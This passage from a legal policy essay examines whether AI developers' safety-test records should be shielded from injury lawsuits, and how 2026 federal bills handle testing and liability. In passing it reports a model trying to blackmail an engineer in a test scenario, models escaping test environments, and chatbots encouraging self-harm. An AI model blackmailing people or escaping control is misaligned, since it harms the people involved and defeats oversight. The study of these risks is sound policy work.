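| What the family can see | All relevant records | All relevant records | Chat history, published results, a list of withheld documents | Chat history and published results |
| Proof of foreseeability | The test log | Public evidence | Public evidence | Makes no difference |
| Proof of breach | The report and the rejected limit | An expert who has the company's prompts | An expert who does not | Makes no difference |
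| Proof of causation | Chat history, log and report | Chat history, log and report | Chat history and the expert's own tests | Makes no difference |
| Punitive damages | Possible | Possible but hard to win | Very unlikely | Only if an exception applies |

### Compensation

A shield that weakens a family's case can prevent them from suing if it makes the case too risky for a lawyer to take. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award and pay the costs of the lawsuit themselves until they win. Suppose the woman's injury will cost $9 million, and her lawyer would keep a third of any award and pay all the costs. With a 60% chance of winning under ordinary law, the lawyer expects a fee of $1.8 million, well above the $800,000 in costs.

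If a use restriction cuts the chance to 45% and raises the costs to $900,000, the expected fee is $1.35 million and the case is still worth taking. If a full privilege cuts the chance to 25% and raises the costs to $1.2 million, because the expert has to search for the flaw, the expected fee is only $750,000. The family would have won one time in four, but the lawyer would turn it away. (All of these figures are invented.)

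If the company does not pay for the woman's care, then she, her relatives, her insurer or the taxpayer will. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity forces injured people to bear losses they are not responsible for. Its analysis also quotes a coalition that includes the Children's Advocacy Institute, which said that if a certified AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, the developer would owe nothing. Both objections were to immunity. A rule of evidence still lets people sue, though this does little for a family that cannot find a lawyer.

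A legislature could pay victims from a public fund, as Congress did for vaccine injuries when it limited lawsuits against manufacturers. None of the AI bills described earlier would create one. A fund could cover the woman's care, but it would give the company no reason to add a message limit unless the company's contributions depended on its safety record.

### Punitive damages and settlement pressure

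Compensation alone can leave a company with too little reason to be careful, because many injured people never sue. Suppose the message limit would cost the company $30 million in lost revenue and prevent ten injuries of $9 million each. If only a quarter of the victims sue and win, the company expects to pay $22.5 million without the limit, so leaving it out saves money but causes $90 million of harm. If juries added punitive damages equal to the compensation, the company would expect to pay $45 million and would adopt the limit. A shield that kept proof of recklessness out of court would block those punitive damages and make it cheaper to leave the limit out again.

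The prospect of punitive damages discourages both careless releases and risky tests. A repair condition partly separates these effects, since a company that ignored a finding would lose its protection. But the company in this example did make a repair, and a judge might well find it adequate.

The analyst's report would also put pressure on the company to settle, and the company would be paying partly for silence. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, by Jacob and Shapira, cites findings that defendants in medical malpractice cases paid more to settle than they would have paid after losing at trial. It also describes how doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied in the 1990s to replace negligence with strict liability, even though this would have made it easier for patients to win. Their explanation is that insurance covers the damages but not the harm that a finding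 of fault does to a doctor's reputation. Developers may similarly care more about keeping their documents private than about the damages in any one case.

Plaintiffs' lawyers want to preserve this pressure. Sean Domnick of the American Association for Justice, which represents them, wrote in a statement to a U.S. Senate forum on AI that large technology companies accept regulators' fines as a cost of doing business, and that only lawsuits or the threat of them brought change with tobacco, opioids and bank fraud. His association's members earn their living from such suits, and he overstates their role, since taxes and smoking bans also changed the tobacco industry. But lawsuits did expose tobacco companies' internal research, which a privilege for safety studies might have kept hidden.

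### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits can also benefit people who never sue, by revealing dangers to regulators, journalists and customers. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that courts have advantages over agencies in producing this information because the two sides in a lawsuit have opposing interests and similar stakes, and interest groups have less influence over the process.

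Some of the best evidence comes from car recalls. Ramakrishnan cites Reynolds's *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (2017) as evidence that private lawyers play a "direct, investigatory role" in starting recalls. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary of that research by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a consumer group, describes how the lawyers question witnesses under oath, obtain documents and hire experts to examine parts. In the recalls that Reynolds examined, which included Takata's airbags and General Motors' ignition switches, lawsuits uncovered defects whose existence or extent manufacturers, regulators and the public had not known. Recalls that followed lawsuits were on average four times larger than others, and the vast majority involved more dangerous defects.

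Those averages do not show that the lawsuits caused the recalls. Lawyers prefer to sue over defects that injure many people, and such defects would often lead to large recalls anyway. Individual cases are more persuasive. GM's switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Jacob and Shapira write that it took several lawsuits by victims' families to make the regulator act, although information about the problem had existed for years. In one lawsuit, an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in Georgia in 2010, compared switches and found that GM had changed the part without changing the part number. The family's lawyer could then question GM's staff about the change under oath.

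Jacob and Shapira's other main example, the chemical company DuPont, is closer to AI because outsiders knew so little about the product. DuPont released C8, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, for decades without telling regulators or the public. A farmer who lived next to its plant in West Virginia sued, and the company had to hand over internal documents that revealed the danger. The documents and press attention eventually pushed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the chemical.

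Lawsuits have begun to reveal technology companies' tests as well. In New Mexico's case, an expert witness cited Meta's own finding that its chatbots broke content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube’s Design* describes a consistent gap between the internal data released in American lawsuits and what Meta and TikTok had reported under European law.

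A full privilege would keep such documents from everyone outside the company, and immunity would usually end a case before anyone had to produce them. A use restriction would let the family's lawyers get the documents but not use them to prove fault. The lawyers would then have less reason to file them in court or show them to a jury, which is usually the only way the public sees discovery documents. The public could therefore lose more than the family under a use restriction.

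Much of this information already stays hidden without any shield. Jacob and Shapira report that most settlements are confidential. Many companies also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration, a practice that Domnick wants Congress to ban. Jacob and Shapira consider arbitration worse for the public than a secret settlement, because a lawsuit that settles usually leaves at least a complaint in the court's files. Investigative reporters told Shapira that they search those files for repeated complaints about the same doctor or product.

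Jacob and Shapira suggest that courts release the basic details of earlier suits once, say, a fifth family has sued over the same defect. A legislature could attach a similar rule to a use restriction, making test records about a danger public after several injuries. Developers that fear publicity more than damages would then have less incentive to test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the verdicts against Meta, points out that court cases are also slow and deal with past conduct. A defective car may stay on the road for 15 years, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by the time of a trial. The trial could still show whether the company tends to ignore its testers. Jacob and Shapira themselves say there is only "suggestive" evidence that litigation improves behaviour through its effect on reputation.

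The Center for Justice & Democracy complains that damage caps, confidential settlements and protective orders (which limit who can see discovery documents) make it harder for lawyers to uncover defects. The Center was not writing about AI, and the Californian groups that opposed SB 813 objected to immunity. A rule that shielded only test results would take less from injured people than immunity would, but it would hide the documents that lawyers in the car cases most wanted.

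### Evidence that would not otherwise exist

Supporters of a shield can reply that injured people lose nothing if the evidence would not have existed without it. If the companion chatbot's developer ran its tests only because of the shield, the family would be no worse off in court than if there had been no tests, and the safeguard that followed made the injury less likely. But if the developer would have run the tests anyway, the shield takes evidence from the family without making the chatbot safer.

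A shield usually covers both the tests a developer would have run anyway and the extra tests it runs because of the shield. Suppose a developer would run 90 tests a year without a shield and 100 with one. If each of the ten extra tests prevents $2 million of harm, the shield prevents $20 million of harm. If losing the evidence from each of the other 90 does $300,000 of harm by weakening deterrence and leaving the public uninformed, the shield causes $27 million of harm. If the developer would have run only 80 tests without the shield, it would prevent $40 million of harm and cause $24 million. With these invented figures, the shield is worth having only if at least 13% of the tests it protects would not have been run without it.

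Nobody knows the real percentage, but it probably varies greatly between tests. After Raine and the lawsuits that followed, a company selling a companion chatbot has strong reasons to test for self-harm even without a shield, so the reply is weak in the invented case. It is much stronger for a long study of whether users become dependent on the chatbot. This difference supports limiting a shield to tests that developers rarely run.

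This arithmetic leaves out a moral objection. A company that releases a chatbot it knows is dangerous treats its users worse than a company that does not know. A safe harbour can prompt the research that reveals the danger, then stop an injured user from proving that the company knew.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the tests

Another reply is that the family does not need the developer's tests because outside experts can run their own. Outside testing worked in New Mexico, where the attorney general's undercover investigators used methods modelled on an investigation that researchers carried out with the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *C4D and the Courts*. The investigators could do this because the service was still running and they could open accounts on it.

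Repeating a chatbot test after an injury is hard because the expert needs the version the victim used, including its hidden instructions, safety software and any information it had stored about them. Companies change these often and also withdraw old models. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, and brought it back after users objected, according to press reports that Ramakrishnan cites. A company generally has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but by then it may already have changed or deleted that version.

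Even with the right version, an expert may need a great many conversations to find a rare failure. If a chatbot fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the safeguard in place, the red team's prompts produced failures 2% of the time. An expert with those prompts would need about 150 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the expert had to write new prompts and they produced failures only 0.1% of the time, the same chance would take about 3,000 conversations, each hundreds of messages long. The expert would have the red team's prompts under a use restriction but not under a full privilege, so this reply is a much better defence of use restrictions than of a full privilege.

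The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) similarly warns that testing is difficult when outsiders can see only what customers see. Anyone can check whether a calculator adds correctly, but it is nearly impossible to tell from the outside how a college admissions algorithm weighs essays against grades. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, the encouragement is at least visible in its output, but an outside expert still cannot see why it happened or which safeguard failed.

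The family may also struggle to find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the best independent testing organisations and make up much of their staff. Some probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also rely on the companies to give them access to models voluntarily, so they have a strong reason not to testify against the companies. He thinks academics have strong, though different, reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A court could order access for a particular case, but it could not easily stop a company from denying the expert access to its next model.

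If a plaintiff finds an expert and the right version of the model, new tests can replace much of the lost evidence of breach and causation, but they can't show what the developer knew, which the plaintiff must prove to get punitive damages.

### Letting the model's conduct prove the case

A legislature could also offset a shield by making fault easier to prove. Ramakrishnan's "behavioral malfunction" doctrine would do this for the worst conduct, but he wants courts to add it to ordinary negligence law, under which plaintiffs could still obtain and use the company's records. He does not propose it as part of a shield.

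The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. Many states have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of an AI malfunction. In one, the model behaves much as a human would and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. In the other, it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. His examples include encouraging a user to commit suicide and confirming the delusions of an obviously psychotic user.

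Ramakrishnan would infer fault because a developer whose model does such a thing has probably missed a serious risk that some precaution would have detected, or known about the risk and released the model anyway. A plaintiff who proved the malfunction would reach the jury without further evidence of breach, though the jury could still find that the developer had been careful. He also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. In either version, the plaintiff would have to prove causation.

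In the invented case, the family could establish the malfunction from the chat history alone. The family would reach the jury even under a full privilege, and its lawyer would have a better reason to take the case. The company would then want to show the jury its safeguard and the improved retest, but it would have to give up the privilege and reveal the analyst's report too. Under the stronger version, the company might have no other way to win. The doctrine would not help the family if the company had immunity.

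The doctrine might also make a shield unnecessary for some dangers. In the earlier worked example, the developer would test without a shield if its chance of paying after not testing were above 46%. If the doctrine raised that chance to 50%, the developer would test anyway, and adding a shield would cut the chance that victims of a known flaw win from 90% to 50%.

The doctrine helps least with harms that involve no single shocking message. A chatbot that gradually draws a teenager away from her friends might never say anything that is criminal or obviously violates a safety expectation, so her family would still need the company's research to show that it had this effect. Parties would also dispute whether the doctrine applies when a chatbot gave both harmful and helpful replies. In Raine, a judge would have to decide whether ChatGPT's worst replies amounted to a malfunction even if, as OpenAI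 says, it also urged Adam to seek help.

Easier proof can also reduce what the public learns. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs who do not have to prove fault have less reason to investigate a company's precautions and internal debates. Reynolds prefers a more demanding test for defective designs partly because it makes plaintiffs hire engineers. But Ramakrishnan doubts that it is fair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. He also expects plaintiffs to keep investigating because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring them punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He cites the many complaints against OpenAI that describe rushed safety testing.

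His second answer assumes that plaintiffs can use what they find. If a shield kept test results and warnings from the jury, the family could win compensation using the chat history but would gain little by learning what the managers had known.

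## Requiring tests instead of shielding them

A legislature can encourage more testing without shielding the results. It could make failing to test so costly that no sensible developer would choose it, or forbid companies to release models they have not tested. Under either approach, injured people could still use the test results as evidence.

### Making ignorance expensive

Ramakrishnan lists several changes to negligence law that he thinks only legislatures could make. Under each, a developer that lost a lawsuit would pay more if it had failed to take a specified step, such as looking for the danger.

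One option is to make a developer pay extra damages, on top of compensation, if it failed to discover the harmful incident and disclose it to the public or the government. A milder version would require this only if the developer had not taken reasonable measures to do so. Suppose a chatbot encourages several users to harm themselves and the company never searches its logs for such conversations. Under ordinary law, the company can say that it did not know, but under this rule its ignorance would increase the damages. The milder version is fairer to a company that searched carefully and missed the incident, but it would lead to long arguments about how good the search was.

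Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that did not hire competent and credibly independent outsiders to periodically investigate the relevant kind of risk. This could encourage testing before release. In the earlier worked example, a developer expected to pay $6 million if it did not test and $9.2 million if it tested without a shield. Extra damages of more than about 53% of the compensation would make testing the cheaper choice, if an outside evaluator ran the test.

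That calculation assumes the victims of an untested model win 30% of the time. If the harm is slow and hard to trace, they might win only 3% of the time, and not testing would cost the developer $0.6 million. Extra damages would then have to exceed 14 times the compensation. Courts might not allow that, because the Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The penalty is therefore weakest for the harms that Wagner worried about, where a company's ignorance prevents victims from winning.

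A legislature could also make officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had employed no independent investigators. This would address the problem of limited assets, which gave the developer described earlier, with $20 million, little reason to test for a much larger harm. Its directors would risk their own savings unless the company hired independent investigators. Those savings would cover very little of the harm, so the rule would work mainly as a deterrent, which directors' insurance might weaken.

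A developer could satisfy either rule by hiring an evaluator and ignoring its findings. Victims could still sue for ordinary negligence and use the evaluator's report, which gives the developer a reason to hire an evaluator that won't find much. Courts would have to decide which evaluators count as competent and independent.

Ramakrishnan's last option applies if a developer causes a catastrophe that a precaution already used by a comparable company might have prevented. The developer could owe penalties or extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable. If one company started testing whether its models could escape from their test environments, the others would have a strong reason to do the same. But companies would also have a reason to discourage each other from adopting expensive new precautions.

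### Why he does not think damages are enough

Ramakrishnan considers these options worth studying but doubts that any of them can adequately correct the incentives. Liability always gives a company some reason not to learn about harm it may have to pay for, and all the penalties depend on someone being injured and winning a lawsuit.

Ramakrishnan also describes how liability can make a company less careful after a disaster. Suppose a developer owns $10 billion and learns that it will probably owe $30 billion. Rushing out a risky new model might earn it $25 billion and save the company. If the model causes a second disaster, the owners lose nothing more, because they were already going to lose everything. He calls this gambling "for resurrection". He thinks negligence reduces the temptation somewhat, because a company that behaves recklessly while awaiting trial may turn the jury against it.

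He therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and must empower independent firms or officials to check that they do. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he had instead argued for building on tort law, because detailed regulation might be premature when highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging. He cites Gabriel Weil for the opposing view that liability can remain the main way of governing these dangers.

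### The Senate negotiations

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon.

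Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

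*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that the main dispute was over who runs the tests and that the negotiators had published no text. Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only after the November election.

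The senators had not made public the wording that would determine whether injured people could use the required proof in court. In many states, a plaintiff can show negligence by proving that the defendant broke a safety statute, so a federal duty of care could help victims even if the bill had no provision on lawsuits. But Congress could allow only the government to enforce the duty. If the ban on state laws covered injury claims, it could leave the victims of an AI-assisted attack with no claim.

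### Why a duty limited to known risks would reward ignorance

The headline of Rozen's article refers to "known" risks, but the duty the article describes is not limited to them. Such a limit would greatly change developers' incentives.

Suppose a law requires developers to repair the catastrophic flaws they know about. A test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that costs $20 million to repair. Leaving lawsuits aside, testing costs the developer $5 million on average ($1 million + 0.2 × $20 million), and not testing costs nothing. Raising the fine for leaving a known flaw unrepaired would not encourage testing, because a developer that has not tested does not know of a flaw.

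A duty to test would fix this if the penalty for breaking it were large enough. If regulators detected half of all skipped tests, the fine for each one detected would have to exceed $10 million.

Courts could also treat a company as knowing what it had deliberately avoided finding out. However, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court limited this rule to defendants who believe a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that thought there was a 20% chance of a flaw would not meet that standard.

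A duty to take "reasonable steps" is better, since looking for dangers is often reasonable. But officials would have to decide which investigations were reasonable, and a developer might know much more than the officials about where to look. A specific duty to test would be easier to enforce.

### The House bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft U.S. House bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would require outside audits of the developers of the most advanced models, with possible civil penalties, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues' *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It would also override state laws on model development for three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements. According to a summary quoted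 in The Hill's *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (2026), the draft "expressly does not preempt" common law remedies, which include negligence suits.

The FRONTIER Act, a later bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has more detailed rules. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the assessor would report any serious weakness in how the company manages catastrophic risk and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to answer in writing, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the answer was adequate.

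This exchange would help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger on a certain date, that an expert had recommended a precaution, and what the company decided to do. The bill has no rule on whether plaintiffs can obtain or use these documents, so the ordinary rules would apply. The hearsay rule might stop a plaintiff from using the assessor's report to prove that the model was dangerous, because the company did not write it. But the plaintiff could use the report to show what the assessor had told the company, and could use the company's written answer as its own statement.

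The bill does protect assessors, since victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor that had missed the danger only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Assessors would still have a reason to be thorough, because the Commerce Department would revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The assessor would keep its licence only if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

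In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model. The first order could last at most 45 days, but the secretary could replace it before it expired with a renewable 90-day order.

The FRONTIER Act would not have required OpenAI to run the tests that the Raines say it skipped. A catastrophic risk under the bill must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed 60 users in separate conversations would probably not meet that definition. The bill would leave states free to adopt their own rules protecting children from AI, including rules on content that promotes self-harm.

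The July bill does not mention common law remedies, but it preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, which should include negligence and the rules of discovery. It would probably stop a state from adopting the extra damages Ramakrishnan proposes for failing to employ outside evaluators, at least for catastrophic risks, because such a law would target AI developers and concern outside auditing. Only Congress could then adopt that penalty.

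### Other federal proposals

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on 7 October a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks. The House draft aims to do the opposite of shielding developers, though easier lawsuits could also make them more reluctant to test unless the law penalises them for not knowing the risks.

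An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let developers deploy their most powerful systems only if they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that violators would face daily fines.

Developers have asked for some requirements too. In September, OpenAI said it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in October. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A company that already tests carefully has a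 commercial reason to support a mandate, since its competitors would have to bear the same costs.

Advocacy groups want the government to set the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate to require independent audits and let states set stricter rules than Congress.

| Proposal | Testing or assessment | Power to block a model | Effect on private lawsuits |
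|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Under negotiation | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | No published text by mid-September |
| House draft, June 2026 | Outside audits | Not among the main provisions reported | Preserves common law remedies, according to a summary |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly audits, and licensed assessors for the largest developers | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks | Preserves generally applicable laws; no rule on using test results |
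| House Democratic draft, October 2026 | Mainly about lawsuits | Mainly about lawsuits | Would make it easier to sue developers |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Mainly reported for its power to block models | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks | Not among the provisions reported |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that members were already discussing what the next Congress should do. It also quoted a governance expert who saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent tests.

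### Who controls an evaluator's findings

A developer required to run tests can still choose easy ones, so most of these proposals involve outsiders. Today, outside evaluators usually depend on the developer's cooperation. These include METR, which Ramakrishnan describes as perhaps the leading independent red-teaming nonprofit.

A developer that gives an evaluator access voluntarily can decide which records the evaluator sees, ask to read the report before publication and insist on removing confidential passages. If the evaluator refuses to publish a report it considers misleading, or tells readers that the developer removed something important, it risks losing access to the next model.

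These agreements do not bind people who sue the developer. A plaintiff can demand the full report from the developer in discovery and subpoena the evaluator for its notes. A judge may limit who sees trade secrets, but a promise of confidentiality does not by itself make a document privileged. The developer has a better argument for privilege if its lawyers hired the evaluator to help them give legal advice, although the Capital One ruling shows that this argument can easily fail. A developer worried about subpoenas might ask for a spoken briefing instead of a written report.

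Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep bad findings from the government. The developer would control the public version and could remove trade secrets and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things, but would have to describe and justify each removal. The term "risk-prevention mechanisms" is broad enough that a developer might use it to remove an account of how a safeguard failed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a removal. An injured person could not request this review but could ask a court for the full report.

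The bill also requires a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor's pay could not depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. But the developer could forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies, so a plaintiff who subpoenaed the auditor might get very little and would then have to rely on the developer's copies.

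### What required tests miss

A rule that names specific tests can leave out an important one. If a law in 2024 had required developers to test whether chatbots gave self-harm advice, OpenAI might have complied by testing GPT-4o on isolated questions. The model scored 100% on such questions, according to the Raines' complaint. OpenAI would not have had to measure how the model behaved in long conversations. Regulators could add a test of long conversations later, but developers can train a model to pass any test they know about in advance.

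The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because assessors would propose their own methods when applying for a licence, and could lose the licence if the methods became obsolete. The methods could therefore change faster than regulations. But developers would choose and pay the assessors, and an assessor known for difficult tests might attract fewer clients.

Government testing has a different weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require an evaluation by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before each release. The centre could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the centre's staff and tools. The institute also suggests that, with roughly five leading developers,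 the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

Even a well-funded regulator might not know which tests to require. Ramakrishnan believes that learning more about the risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing advanced AI. That is a good reason to make companies investigate, but while so much is unknown, nobody outside them can write a complete list of tests. For example, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario in which it often tried to blackmail an engineer. A regulator might not have thought to require an experiment like this.

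A mandate may discourage research beyond the required tests. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of care, but not conclusive proof. A developer that has passed every required test has a good record to show a jury, and an extra study might weaken that record.

Reporting rules can have a similar effect. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The bill exempts deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but has no similar exemption for loss of control. A team that deliberately tested whether models could escape might therefore have to report every test in which one did, and could avoid those reports by not testing.

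### Shielding only the additional research

A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a set of basic tests, leaving their results fully usable in court, and shielding only the voluntary research that goes beyond them. Developers would have to run the required tests, so letting injured people use the results would not reduce the number of tests. The shield would protect studies that a developer might otherwise avoid.

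In an earlier example, a developer ran 90 tests a year without a shield and 100 with one. The ten extra tests prevented $20 million of harm, but hiding the results of the other 90 caused $27 million of harm. Suppose the law required 85 of those 90 tests and shielded only the tests it didn't require. The shield would cover the ten extra tests and five that the developer would have run anyway. It would still prevent $20 million of harm but cause only $1.5 million.

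Lending law already works roughly this way, since its self-test privilege doesn't cover data that lenders must collect by law. But lenders seem to run few of the tests the privilege protects, which is a reason for caution.

Different people in AI policy support different parts of the combination. Ramakrishnan wants compulsory investigation but does not propose a shield for voluntary research. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested "narrowly-scoped" protection for good-faith audits, which could provide that shield, though the group did not limit the protection to research beyond a legal minimum. The FRONTIER Act includes the requirements but not the shield. Representative Moran's bill comes closer to reversing the combination, because it would shield the reports that developers must file and leave most of their voluntary test logs open to discovery.

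The set of required tests would change as regulators learned more. A developer might hesitate to start a three-year study if a new rule could make it compulsory in the second year and expose all its results. The law could prevent this by fixing a test's status on the day it began. Regulators would also need to see the shielded findings to know which tests to require next. A developer could send these findings in confidence, on the condition that the agency could use them to write new rules but plaintiffs could not use them to prove fault.

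Developers might also exploit the boundary by doing the required test badly and saving their careful testing for the voluntary one. Suppose the law requires chatbot companies to test conversations of 100 messages. A company passes that test, then voluntarily tests conversations of 600 messages and finds that the chatbot encourages self-harm. If the shield covers the second test, a family suing the company can show the jury only the passing result. If it doesn't, the company may never run the longer test. A repair condition would help, because the company would lose the shield if it didn't fix the flaw. Once the regulator had seen the result, it could also require tests of longer conversations, though only for later models.
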